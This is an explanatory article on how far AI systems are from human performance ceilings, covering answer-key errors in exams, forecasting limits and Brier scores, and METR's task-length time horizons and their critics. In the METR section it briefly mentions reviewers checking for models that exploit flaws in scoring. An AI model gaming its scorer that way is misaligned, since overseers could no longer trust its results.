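Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected 13 (18%) of the diagnoses in the answer key. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 29%. If the unreviewed cases had the same error rate, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on them, close to the system's 80.3%. But errors in the key cannot explain the physicians' low score of 47%. Dividing by 0.82 to adjust for them would raise that score to 57%, and would raise the system's score by the same proportion.

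The study is strong evidence that the system beats generalists who work alone, in writing, on selected cases. It does not measure how often doctors are wrong in practice. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

### Estimating how often experts err

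These audits suggest a procedure for estimating expert error when the key is uncertain. At least two people from the right field answer each question independently, without seeing the key. Other experts then review every question where someone's answer differs from the key. They see the competing answers in random order and don't know which is official, so they have no reason to defer to it. They can also decide that several answers are right, that none is, or that the question can't be settled.

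The reviewers should also check a random sample of the questions on which everyone agreed, because shared mistakes occur only there. Suppose an expert's answers match the key on 850 of 1,000 questions. Among the 150 mismatches, the reviewers decide that the expert was wrong on 80, the key on 45 and both on 5, and they can't settle the other 20. They then check 100 of the 850 matches and find that the expert and the key made the same mistake on 3, which suggests about 26 shared mistakes among all 850. The expert's estimated errors are 80 + 5 + 26 = 111 out of 980 settled questions, or 11%, compared with a raw error rate of 15%. The key's estimated error rate, calculated the same way, is about 8%. Because the sample contained only three shared mistakes, the expert's error rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 16%.

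Testing the same people again after several months, without telling them their results, separates slips from gaps in knowledge. Suppose someone gets 15% of the questions wrong each time, including 10% that they get wrong both times. If some questions are always beyond them and slips on the rest are random, about 10% of the questions are beyond them and they slip on about 6% of the others. A second look or a colleague could catch many of the slips. The 10% that are beyond them is a better estimate of how far they are from the performance ceiling.

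Machine answers can help reviewers choose which answer keys to re-check. OpenAI used o3's failures this way and left the verdicts to engineers. But if reviewers re-check only the questions a machine appears to have got wrong, every correction to the key raises the machine's score, as happened with the corrected ImageNet labels. Reviewers also never see the questions where the machine and the key share an error. People's apparent mistakes need the same review, and the random sample has to include questions where the machine matched the key. Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar text can share its mistakes.

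## How good a forecaster could be when outcomes are partly chance

A question about the future may not have a right answer yet, whereas an exam question has one even when its official key is wrong. Someone who gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election may have used the available information as well as possible, and the party may still lose. Irreducible uncertainty is the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict from that information. It limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and nobody knows how large it is for most world events. Machines have recently become almost as accurate as the best human forecasters, which could mean either that both are near the limit or that machines are about to overtake people.

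### The Brier score and its floor

Researchers often grade forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

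Let p be the true probability of an event, given everything a forecaster could know, and let q be the forecast. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The last term is the avoidable error, which is zero when q equals p. The best achievable expected score over many events is therefore the average of p(1 − p). For events that are truly 70% likely, this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% for these events has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.1² = 0.22.

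A forecaster with no skill can score 0.25 by always saying 50%, so skill can improve the score by only 0.04. The forecaster who says 80% scores 0.22 instead of 0.21 and so loses a quarter of that improvement.

The lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect is 0.25 for events that are truly 50% likely, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, so a score is hard to judge without knowing how predictable the events were. This minimum also depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose half of the events that seem 70% likely are really 90% likely and the other half 50%. For a forecaster who can tell which are which, the minimum falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

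A forecaster who said 70% for all of these events would still be perfectly calibrated, because 70% of them would happen. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has reached the ceiling. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of New York City, where it rains or snows on about 121 days a year. Predicting a 33% chance every day is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that a 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some important areas. That makes crowd forecasts more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how much a better-informed forecaster could improve on them.

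### Machines against professional forecasters

Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, runs FutureEval, which compares AI systems entered by developers, known as bots, with ten professional forecasters. The professionals answer some of the same questions as the bots, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, combines their forecasts, and compares the result with the professionals' combined forecasts.

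*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest scores. The scores use Metaculus's scoring rule, under which zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
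| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead in both 2026 seasons, but by margins that chance could easily explain. For the spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the result is compatible with a moderate lead for either side. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

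On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal open forecasting competition, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck strongly affects who wins.

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares machines with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It mixes questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also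 the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes this result. It has a commercial interest in people staying ahead of machines, but its objections can be checked. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while machines now answer different ones. The Institute adjusts scores for question difficulty to make them comparable, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had shown that teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight superforecasters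 answered each question, while the company's clients usually get forecasts from at least 16.

Another objection is that machines may score well by copying an accurate market, which cannot make them better than that market. When the Institute gave GPT-4.5 the current market prices, the model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market while relying heavily on market data.

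The objections about the old baseline and the lack of teamwork are sound, and the Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Neither objection applies to FutureEval, where Metaculus combines the forecasts of current professionals who answer the same questions as the bots. Metaculus's statement that professionals had led every season "by a large margin", which Good Judgment cited, is out of date after the spring and summer results. FutureEval is therefore the better evidence that machines have roughly caught up, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

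Machines are probably still behind on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that about a year earlier the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such questions. Experts he had spoken to thought machines had not yet matched top superforecasters on them.

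How far a machine trails human forecasters depends heavily on how much error is unavoidable, which is unknown. According to Good Judgment, in April 2026 superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on ForecastBench's market questions and the best machine had 0.059, an error about 50% larger. If chance accounted for 0.03 of each score, the avoidable error would be 0.009 for the superforecasters and 0.029 for the machine, more than three times as large.

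### What the 2010 study measured

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that the irreducible error is high and that people are already close to the limit. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study with Goel, agrees. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. He expects machines to become no more than slightly superhuman at forecasting, but "wildly superhuman" at most other skills.

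The 2010 study tested how much prediction markets improve on very simple methods. In a prediction market, people bet on outcomes, and the prices imply forecasts. Goel and colleagues covered more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Their football model used only the home advantage and each team's share of wins in its last 16 games:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share − visitors' share)/2

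A team that had won 12 of its last 16 games would have a 70.5% chance of winning at home against a team that had won 8 of its last 16. For films, the model used the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches in the week before opening.

Goel and colleagues measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. For yes-or-no events, this is the square root of the Brier score. In forecasting the final points difference in football, betting markets had an error of 13.3 points, and the simple model's error was 0.4 points, or 3%, higher. In forecasting the logarithm of films' opening-weekend takings, the market's error was 0.65 and the model's was 0.69, or 6% higher. In baseball, the two errors were the same to two decimal places. They concluded that there may be severe limits to prediction.

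In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander replies that these percentages look small because they are percentages of the total error. A model that knew only which team was at home missed by 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records cut the error by about 0.8 points, and using the market's forecast instead cut it by another 0.4. The market's extra information therefore reduced the error about half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

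The result is similar with squared errors. Compared with the home-advantage model, the simple model accounts for about 11% of the variation in results and the market for about 16%, almost one and a half times as much. The other 84% could be chance or information that both methods lacked, and we can't tell which by comparing the two methods.

Alexander also argues that sport is a poor guide because its organisers design it to be unpredictable. They use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since nobody would watch a contest with a known result. Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and separately examined games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. In those games the markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the markets' errors were still only 2% to 4% smaller. This weakens Alexander's objection but doesn't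 remove it, because even those games were between professional teams under the same salary cap. The film results are harder for him to dismiss, since nobody designs takings to be uncertain. He replies that the number of screens a film opens on already distinguishes a blockbuster from a small independent film, so a model that uses this number leaves the market less to add.

His comparison with geopolitics is more persuasive. In the sports data, markets beat a constant guess of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, the professionals beat it by about 0.13, more than three times as much. The limits found in football therefore don't apply to world events. But the professionals still score about 0.12, and the lowest achievable score on those questions could be anywhere below that.

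Skill can make a large difference to forecasting accuracy. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Researchers who took regular forecasters as the human limit would have underestimated how well people can forecast.

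### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that machines will forecast far better than the best people. To estimate how much better, he uses a scale loosely based on Metaculus's results, where GPT-4 scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. Always guessing 50% scores about −20, the best specialised AI forecasters about 30 and professional forecasters about 35. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He then assumes that the best possible machine will outscore the best people by as much as some earlier advance outscored what came before it.

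The advance from simple models to prediction markets gives the lowest ceiling, 56. Alexander doesn't show his working, but the following steps reproduce the figure. The markets' error on films was 6% lower than the model's. Because the Brier score is a squared error, that makes it about 12% lower (1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.12). If Samotsvety is at 50, cutting the 50 points between it and a perfect score by 12% raises its score by 6, to 56. The 3% gain in football would give only 53.

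The forecasting team Samotsvety scores about 50 by its own account of its record, which is 15 points above professional forecasters. Adding the same gain again gives a ceiling of 65.

The comparison with chess gives the highest ceiling, about 85. Alexander estimates that the best engines can now give top players a handicap of 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three because the handicap may still be growing. He takes three pawns to be about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster, which he equates with the 15-point gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. But adding three 15-point gaps to Samotsvety's score of 50 would give 95, not 85.

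To show what these scores would mean, he imagines a prediction market priced at 50% for an event that later happens. The best possible machine would on average have forecast 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which ceiling is right.

These averages understate how much the machine would move the price. Suppose that events priced at 50% happen half the time, and that a calibrated machine moves its forecast up or down from 50% by an amount m equally often. Its average forecast for the events that happen is

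(0.5 + m)² + (0.5 − m)² = 0.5 + 2m²

An average of 54% therefore requires the machine's forecasts to move about 14 percentage points from 50%, to either 64% or 36%, because moves in the wrong direction pull the average back towards 50%. Its expected Brier score would be 0.25 − m², where m is the size of the move written as a fraction (here about 0.14).

| Earlier advance | Ceiling | Average forecast for an event that happens | Typical move from 50% | Expected Brier score |
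|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models to markets | 56 | 54% | 14 points | 0.23 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 17 points | 0.22 |
| Best human to best machine in chess | 85 | 62% | 24 points | 0.19 |

Even forecasts at the lowest ceiling would be valuable to anyone deciding whether to prepare for an event. But the ceilings depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. Alexander took the figure of 50 from a web page he describes as partly an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic in messier conditions. At 40, the team is only 5 points above the professionals' 35, and the same steps give ceilings of about 47, 45 and 55. These are still above the professionals' score, but most of the room for improvement implied by a score of 50 is gone.

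The scale is also a problem because Alexander applied a logarithmic transformation to it, so a rise from −20 to 0 represents more real progress than a rise from 0 to 20. He expects little distortion above zero. But adding the same 15 points again assumes that equal steps represent equal progress everywhere on the scale, and nobody has scored in the region where he places the ceilings. He also says he guessed some of the reference points with rough arithmetic, increasingly with help from AI.

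Chess is the weakest of the comparisons. It has no element of chance, so a player can in principle make no errors, while even the best forecaster of a fair coin can't average a Brier score better than 0.25. Engines also win handicap games partly by leading people into mistakes, as the queen-odds matches showed, and a forecaster has no opponent to mislead.

A larger problem is that none of the three estimates uses any measurement of irreducible uncertainty. If the floor on Metaculus's questions were 0.11 and professionals scored 0.12, no machine could take any of the steps that Alexander describes. His estimates are a reasonable guide to what another advance of a familiar size would be worth, but they give little evidence about whether one is possible. The 2010 study doesn't settle that either, but together with the gap between superforecasters and regular forecasters, it makes some room to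 improve on today's professionals likely. How much room is still unknown.

### Evidence that would separate a plateau from further gains

Alexander estimates that the standard models were gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale in mid-2026, or about 11 a year. If that continues, machines should be clearly ahead of the professionals within a year or two. If professionals are already close to the best score that chance allows, the gains should shrink towards zero.

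Telling these outcomes apart will take more questions than the tournaments now use. The spring comparison had 99 shared questions and a margin of error of 3.6 points. If results varied as much as they did that spring, it would take about 325 questions to distinguish a 2-point lead from chance. The summer's results varied more, and detecting a 2-point lead would have taken about ten times as many questions as that season had.

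Professional forecasters have to answer the same questions as the models at the same time, because people may improve too, especially if they use AI. Older models should also answer each new set of questions. If a new model beats its predecessors at mathematics and programming but not at forecasting, a limit specific to forecasting becomes more plausible.

Bots could also plateau because they copy market prices, which would hold them at the market's accuracy even if better forecasts were possible. Organisers can test for this by hiding the prices, or by checking whether averaging a bot's forecast with the market price gives a better Brier score than the price alone. If it does, the bot's forecast contains information that the price lacks, and the market has not reached the ceiling on accuracy.

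Disagreement between good forecasters sets a minimum for their avoidable error, as disagreement between experts does on an exam. Suppose two systems give an event chances of 60% and 80%. Their avoidable errors average at least 0.1² = 0.01, whatever the event's true probability given what both of them know. If strong systems working independently came to agree closely, and combining their forecasts no longer improved accuracy, they could be near the limit of what their shared information allows. Bots had not clearly reached that stage in spring 2026, when the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though these differences are noisy.

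Comparing forecasts made at different lead times could help show whether the remaining error comes from chance or missed information, even if nobody knows the error floor. Organisers could ask the same questions a year, six months and one month before the answers are known. If machines became as accurate at six months as the best professionals are at one month, people would have been missing information that was available earlier. If machines and people were equally accurate at every lead time, and new models stopped improving on that accuracy, that would suggest that chance accounts for most of the remaining error.

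## Placing a machine on the scale by how long tasks take people

Software tasks depend less on chance than world events do, because a program usually either passes or fails its tests. METR uses time horizons to place machines on a scale of how long such tasks take skilled people.

### Timing the people

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of programming work that take a person up to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven were research problems in machine learning, each meant to occupy an expert for eight hours. These examples show the range:

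| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

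METR's staff did the shortest tasks, and METR hired professionals for the longer ones. These professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the machines, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

METR sets each task's length to the geometric mean of people's completion times on successful attempts, found by multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. In a geometric mean, taking twice as long and taking half as long cancel out, which suits a scale that counts doublings.

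Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 counted as successful. METR discarded the others because the person failed or because of problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Leaving out failures makes a task look shorter than it is for a typical person, since the people who fail would usually have needed more time. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in one hour, another finishes in two, and the other two give up. The geometric mean of the successful times is 85 minutes. If the two who gave up would have needed eight hours each, the geometric mean for all four would be about 3 hours 20 minutes.

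Counting people's failed attempts makes machines look better, because it raises the estimated length of the tasks machines complete. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis this way and found that machines' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Some tasks have no usable human time. For 21 of the original tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length from similar tasks or informal trial runs. People working on the eight-hour research problems try to get the best result they can instead of stopping at a fixed goal, so METR sets the length of these problems at eight hours. It counts a machine as successful if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

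### From success rates to a horizon

The machine attempts each task several times, eight in the original study and six in the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes in case the machine exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR gives less weight to each task in a closely related group, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, so that no one group dominates the result.

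METR then fits a logistic curve, with the logarithm of the human time standing in for difficulty:

log-odds of success = a + b × log2(minutes)

The intercept a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task. The slope b is the change in log-odds each time the task length doubles, and it is negative because machines fail more often on longer tasks.

A hypothetical machine with a = 3 and b = −0.35 has log-odds of 3 on a one-minute task, which is a 95% chance of success. On a 64-minute task, which is six doublings longer, its log-odds are 3 − 6 × 0.35 = 0.9, a 71% chance. Its chance falls to 80% (log-odds of 1.39) at 4.61 doublings, or about 24 minutes, and to 50% (log-odds of zero) at 3/0.35 = 8.57 doublings, or about 380 minutes.

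The 50% and 80% horizons are further apart when the slope is flatter. In the original study, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about an eleventh as long. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

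METR measures progress by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. The line's slope gives the horizon's doubling time.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not how long a machine can work unattended. Machines are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

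A machine with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than an even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would therefore have helped on only about a third of these tasks.

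The two-hour figure is based on people who were new to the problem, as a freelancer or a recent hire would be. Engineers who know a project can be many times faster, as METR's staff were when working on METR's own code. A machine with an eight-hour horizon, measured against newcomers, may therefore be unable to do what such an engineer does in a day.

METR uses "long task" to mean one where each step depends on what the last one revealed, such as debugging a complicated system. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

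The figure applies to software and closely related work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting goals that no program can score.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. They trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon without changing the doubling time much.

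In January 2026 METR revised the test. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then measured 14 models again. The brackets hold 95% intervals:

| Model | Minutes on the original tasks | Minutes on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
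| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (107 to 161), and for models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no fixed rule for choosing them. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which probably explains why later accounts give 293 minutes for Opus 4.5.

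By then the leading models could complete almost all of the tasks in the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model failed so few tasks that a handful of results determined where the curve crossed 50%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

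On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder test, which added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models were weaker where success depended on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

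A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days of the January revision. Comparing only the first and latest horizons gives a slightly slower pace. The horizon grew from one hour to 27 in the 20 months between the two reports, which is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. But the two horizons come from different tasks. The January revision lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55% without any change in the model. If the change in tasks shortened the latest horizon by a similar factor, that would account for most of the difference.

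### Comparing the machine with the people who were timed

A machine's horizon at a fixed success rate does not show whether it is better than people, because people also fail, and more often on longer tasks. On METR's original tasks, a curve fitted to the human attempts falls to 50% success at about 98 minutes. GPT-5's 50% horizon was already longer, at 137 minutes.

The human-relative horizon compares the two curves directly. It is the task length up to which the machine succeeds more often than the measured people do. If the people's curve has intercept a_h and slope b_h, the curves cross where

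log2(minutes) = (a_h − a) / (b − b_h)

Suppose that people's log-odds of success are 2.2 − 0.3x, where x is log2(minutes), and that the invented machine's are still 3 − 0.35x. The machine starts 0.8 ahead and its lead shrinks by 0.05 with each doubling of task length, so the curves cross after 16 doublings, at 65,536 minutes, or about 1,100 hours. The machine's 50% horizon is only 380 minutes, so the two measures put the same machine at very different points on the scale.

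Suppose that a new version has a slope of −0.32. Its 50% horizon rises to 664 minutes, which is less than one doubling. But its log-odds lead over people now shrinks by only 0.02 each time task length doubles, so the curves cross after 40 doublings, at about a trillion minutes, or two million years. At that length, the formula gives both the machine and people about one chance in 18,000 of success. The human-relative horizon has risen 17-million-fold, but the gain on an eight-hour task is far smaller, though still useful. People succeed at such a task 38% of the time, and the machine's success rate has risen from 47% to 54%.

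METR's data produced the same effect in late 2025:

| Model | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 269 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 440 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 444 billion minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of about −0.40, almost the same as the people's −0.39, whereas GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of −0.58. The figure of 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years, comes from dividing by the tiny difference between Claude's slope and the people's, both of which are uncertain.

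The result also depends heavily on how hard the people tried. On the fitted curve, they have a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would have succeeded 50% of the time, and the curve's intercept stayed the same, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39 minutes. METR puts little weight on its human success rates because it doubts that the people had enough incentive to finish.

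The human-relative horizon is the right idea for measuring distance from human level, but the point where two nearly parallel lines cross is a poor way to estimate that distance. It is safer to compare success rates at task lengths that people have attempted. By late 2025, Opus 4.5 was probably ahead of METR's contractors, on average, across the lengths METR had tested, but this doesn't show that it was ahead of engineers with a strong reason to succeed. On the newer tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

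### A small group of people, paid by the hour

The human times have attracted the sharpest criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR found its engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. About 140 of them made 563 attempts at the HCAST tasks, and Witkin calculates that METR's 97 tasks had around three successful attempts each. Witkin argues that so few people from one social network cannot represent software engineers in general.

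Witkin also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour to do the tasks, so slower work earned more. But METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. Anyone who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person received an additional bonus twice as large. At $80 an hour and an average of five hours, someone who finished fastest, in four hours, would earn $320 in hourly pay plus bonuses of $200 and $400, for a total of $920. Someone who succeeded in eight hours would earn $640 plus a $200 bonus, for a total of $840. People therefore had good reason to hurry if they thought they could be the fastest, but otherwise they could earn more by working slowly.

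If people worked slowly, the tasks look too long and the estimates of machines' horizons are too high. Discarding failed attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR accepts that its recorded times are probably longer than an expert who knows the project would need, but argues that a constant error would not change the trend. If every task really took a tenth of the recorded time, every horizon would be a tenth as long and the doubling time would be the same. The machines would be 3.3 doublings behind where the recorded times place them, or about a year at the pace of November 2026.

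That defence fails if the error differs between short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Engineers had guessed how long each task would take, and their guesses were too low for the easiest ones. This made the older models' horizons too short and gave a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year.

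METR's longest tasks could have a similar problem. In the January revision, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people doing them, and the other 26 had estimates. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its best engineers, which would make those tasks look too short and progress at the top of the scale look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data and has asked METR for more data. This doubt is more serious than the sample size because the trend since 2025 depends on the long tasks.

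### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are neater than most real work, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledged from the start. A program scores every task, and none involves working with or against other AI agents. Few tasks penalise a single mistake or limit resources, and the environment rarely changes unless the machine changes it.

To see how much this matters, they checked each of the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them, and none had more than 8. They thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. For each additional kind a task had, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict.

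No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. METR replies that success rates on tasks under an hour had risen by about 40 points since January 2023 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is good evidence that moderate messiness delays machines' success but doesn't prevent it. It can't show what happens on work as messy as a research paper, because none of the tasks resembled that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), drawing on the company's own records, puts its agents' success rate in October at only 46% on research tasks of two to four hours.

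Witkin also points out that about a third of the HCAST tasks have solutions on the public internet, where models may have seen them in training. Of the 46 task families that METR used, Witkin matched 35 to HCAST's records. Eleven of these had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would lengthen horizons, and by different amounts for different models. METR keeps most of its tasks private to limit this, but that doesn't help with tasks whose solutions were already public.

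### Whether half the time is good enough

When Mythos Preview reached the top of the test, some commentators concluded that the test had become too easy for machines. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at 50% success, a low standard for a technology whose main weakness is reliability. At 80% the test could still measure plenty of further progress, and nobody had data for 95% or 99%. The horizon is much shorter at 80% than at 50%, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours.

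METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately without many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result, much as faulty questions distort the top scores on an exam. The invented machine's curve reaches 99% at about two and a half seconds, even though the machine completes most one-hour tasks. Such an estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few trivial tasks.

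METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because in the original study the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. That supports the trend but doesn't answer Marcus's practical point, because an employer who needs a task done correctly nearly every time learns little from a 50% horizon. For comparing machines with people, though, 50% is a stricter standard than it sounds, since METR's contractors succeeded less than half the time on tasks longer than about 98 minutes.

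### Whether human time measures difficulty for machines

*The latest AI scaling graph*, an earlier article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the graph's premise flawed. Marcus and Davis object to rating a problem's difficulty by the time an expert needs, and then rating a machine by the problems it gets right half the time.

How long a task takes people predicts whether machines will fail it. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of that time and models' average success on the task, with models succeeding less often on longer tasks. The match between people and machines was much weaker on the ConceptARC puzzles, where the concepts that were hard for people were not reliably hard for models.

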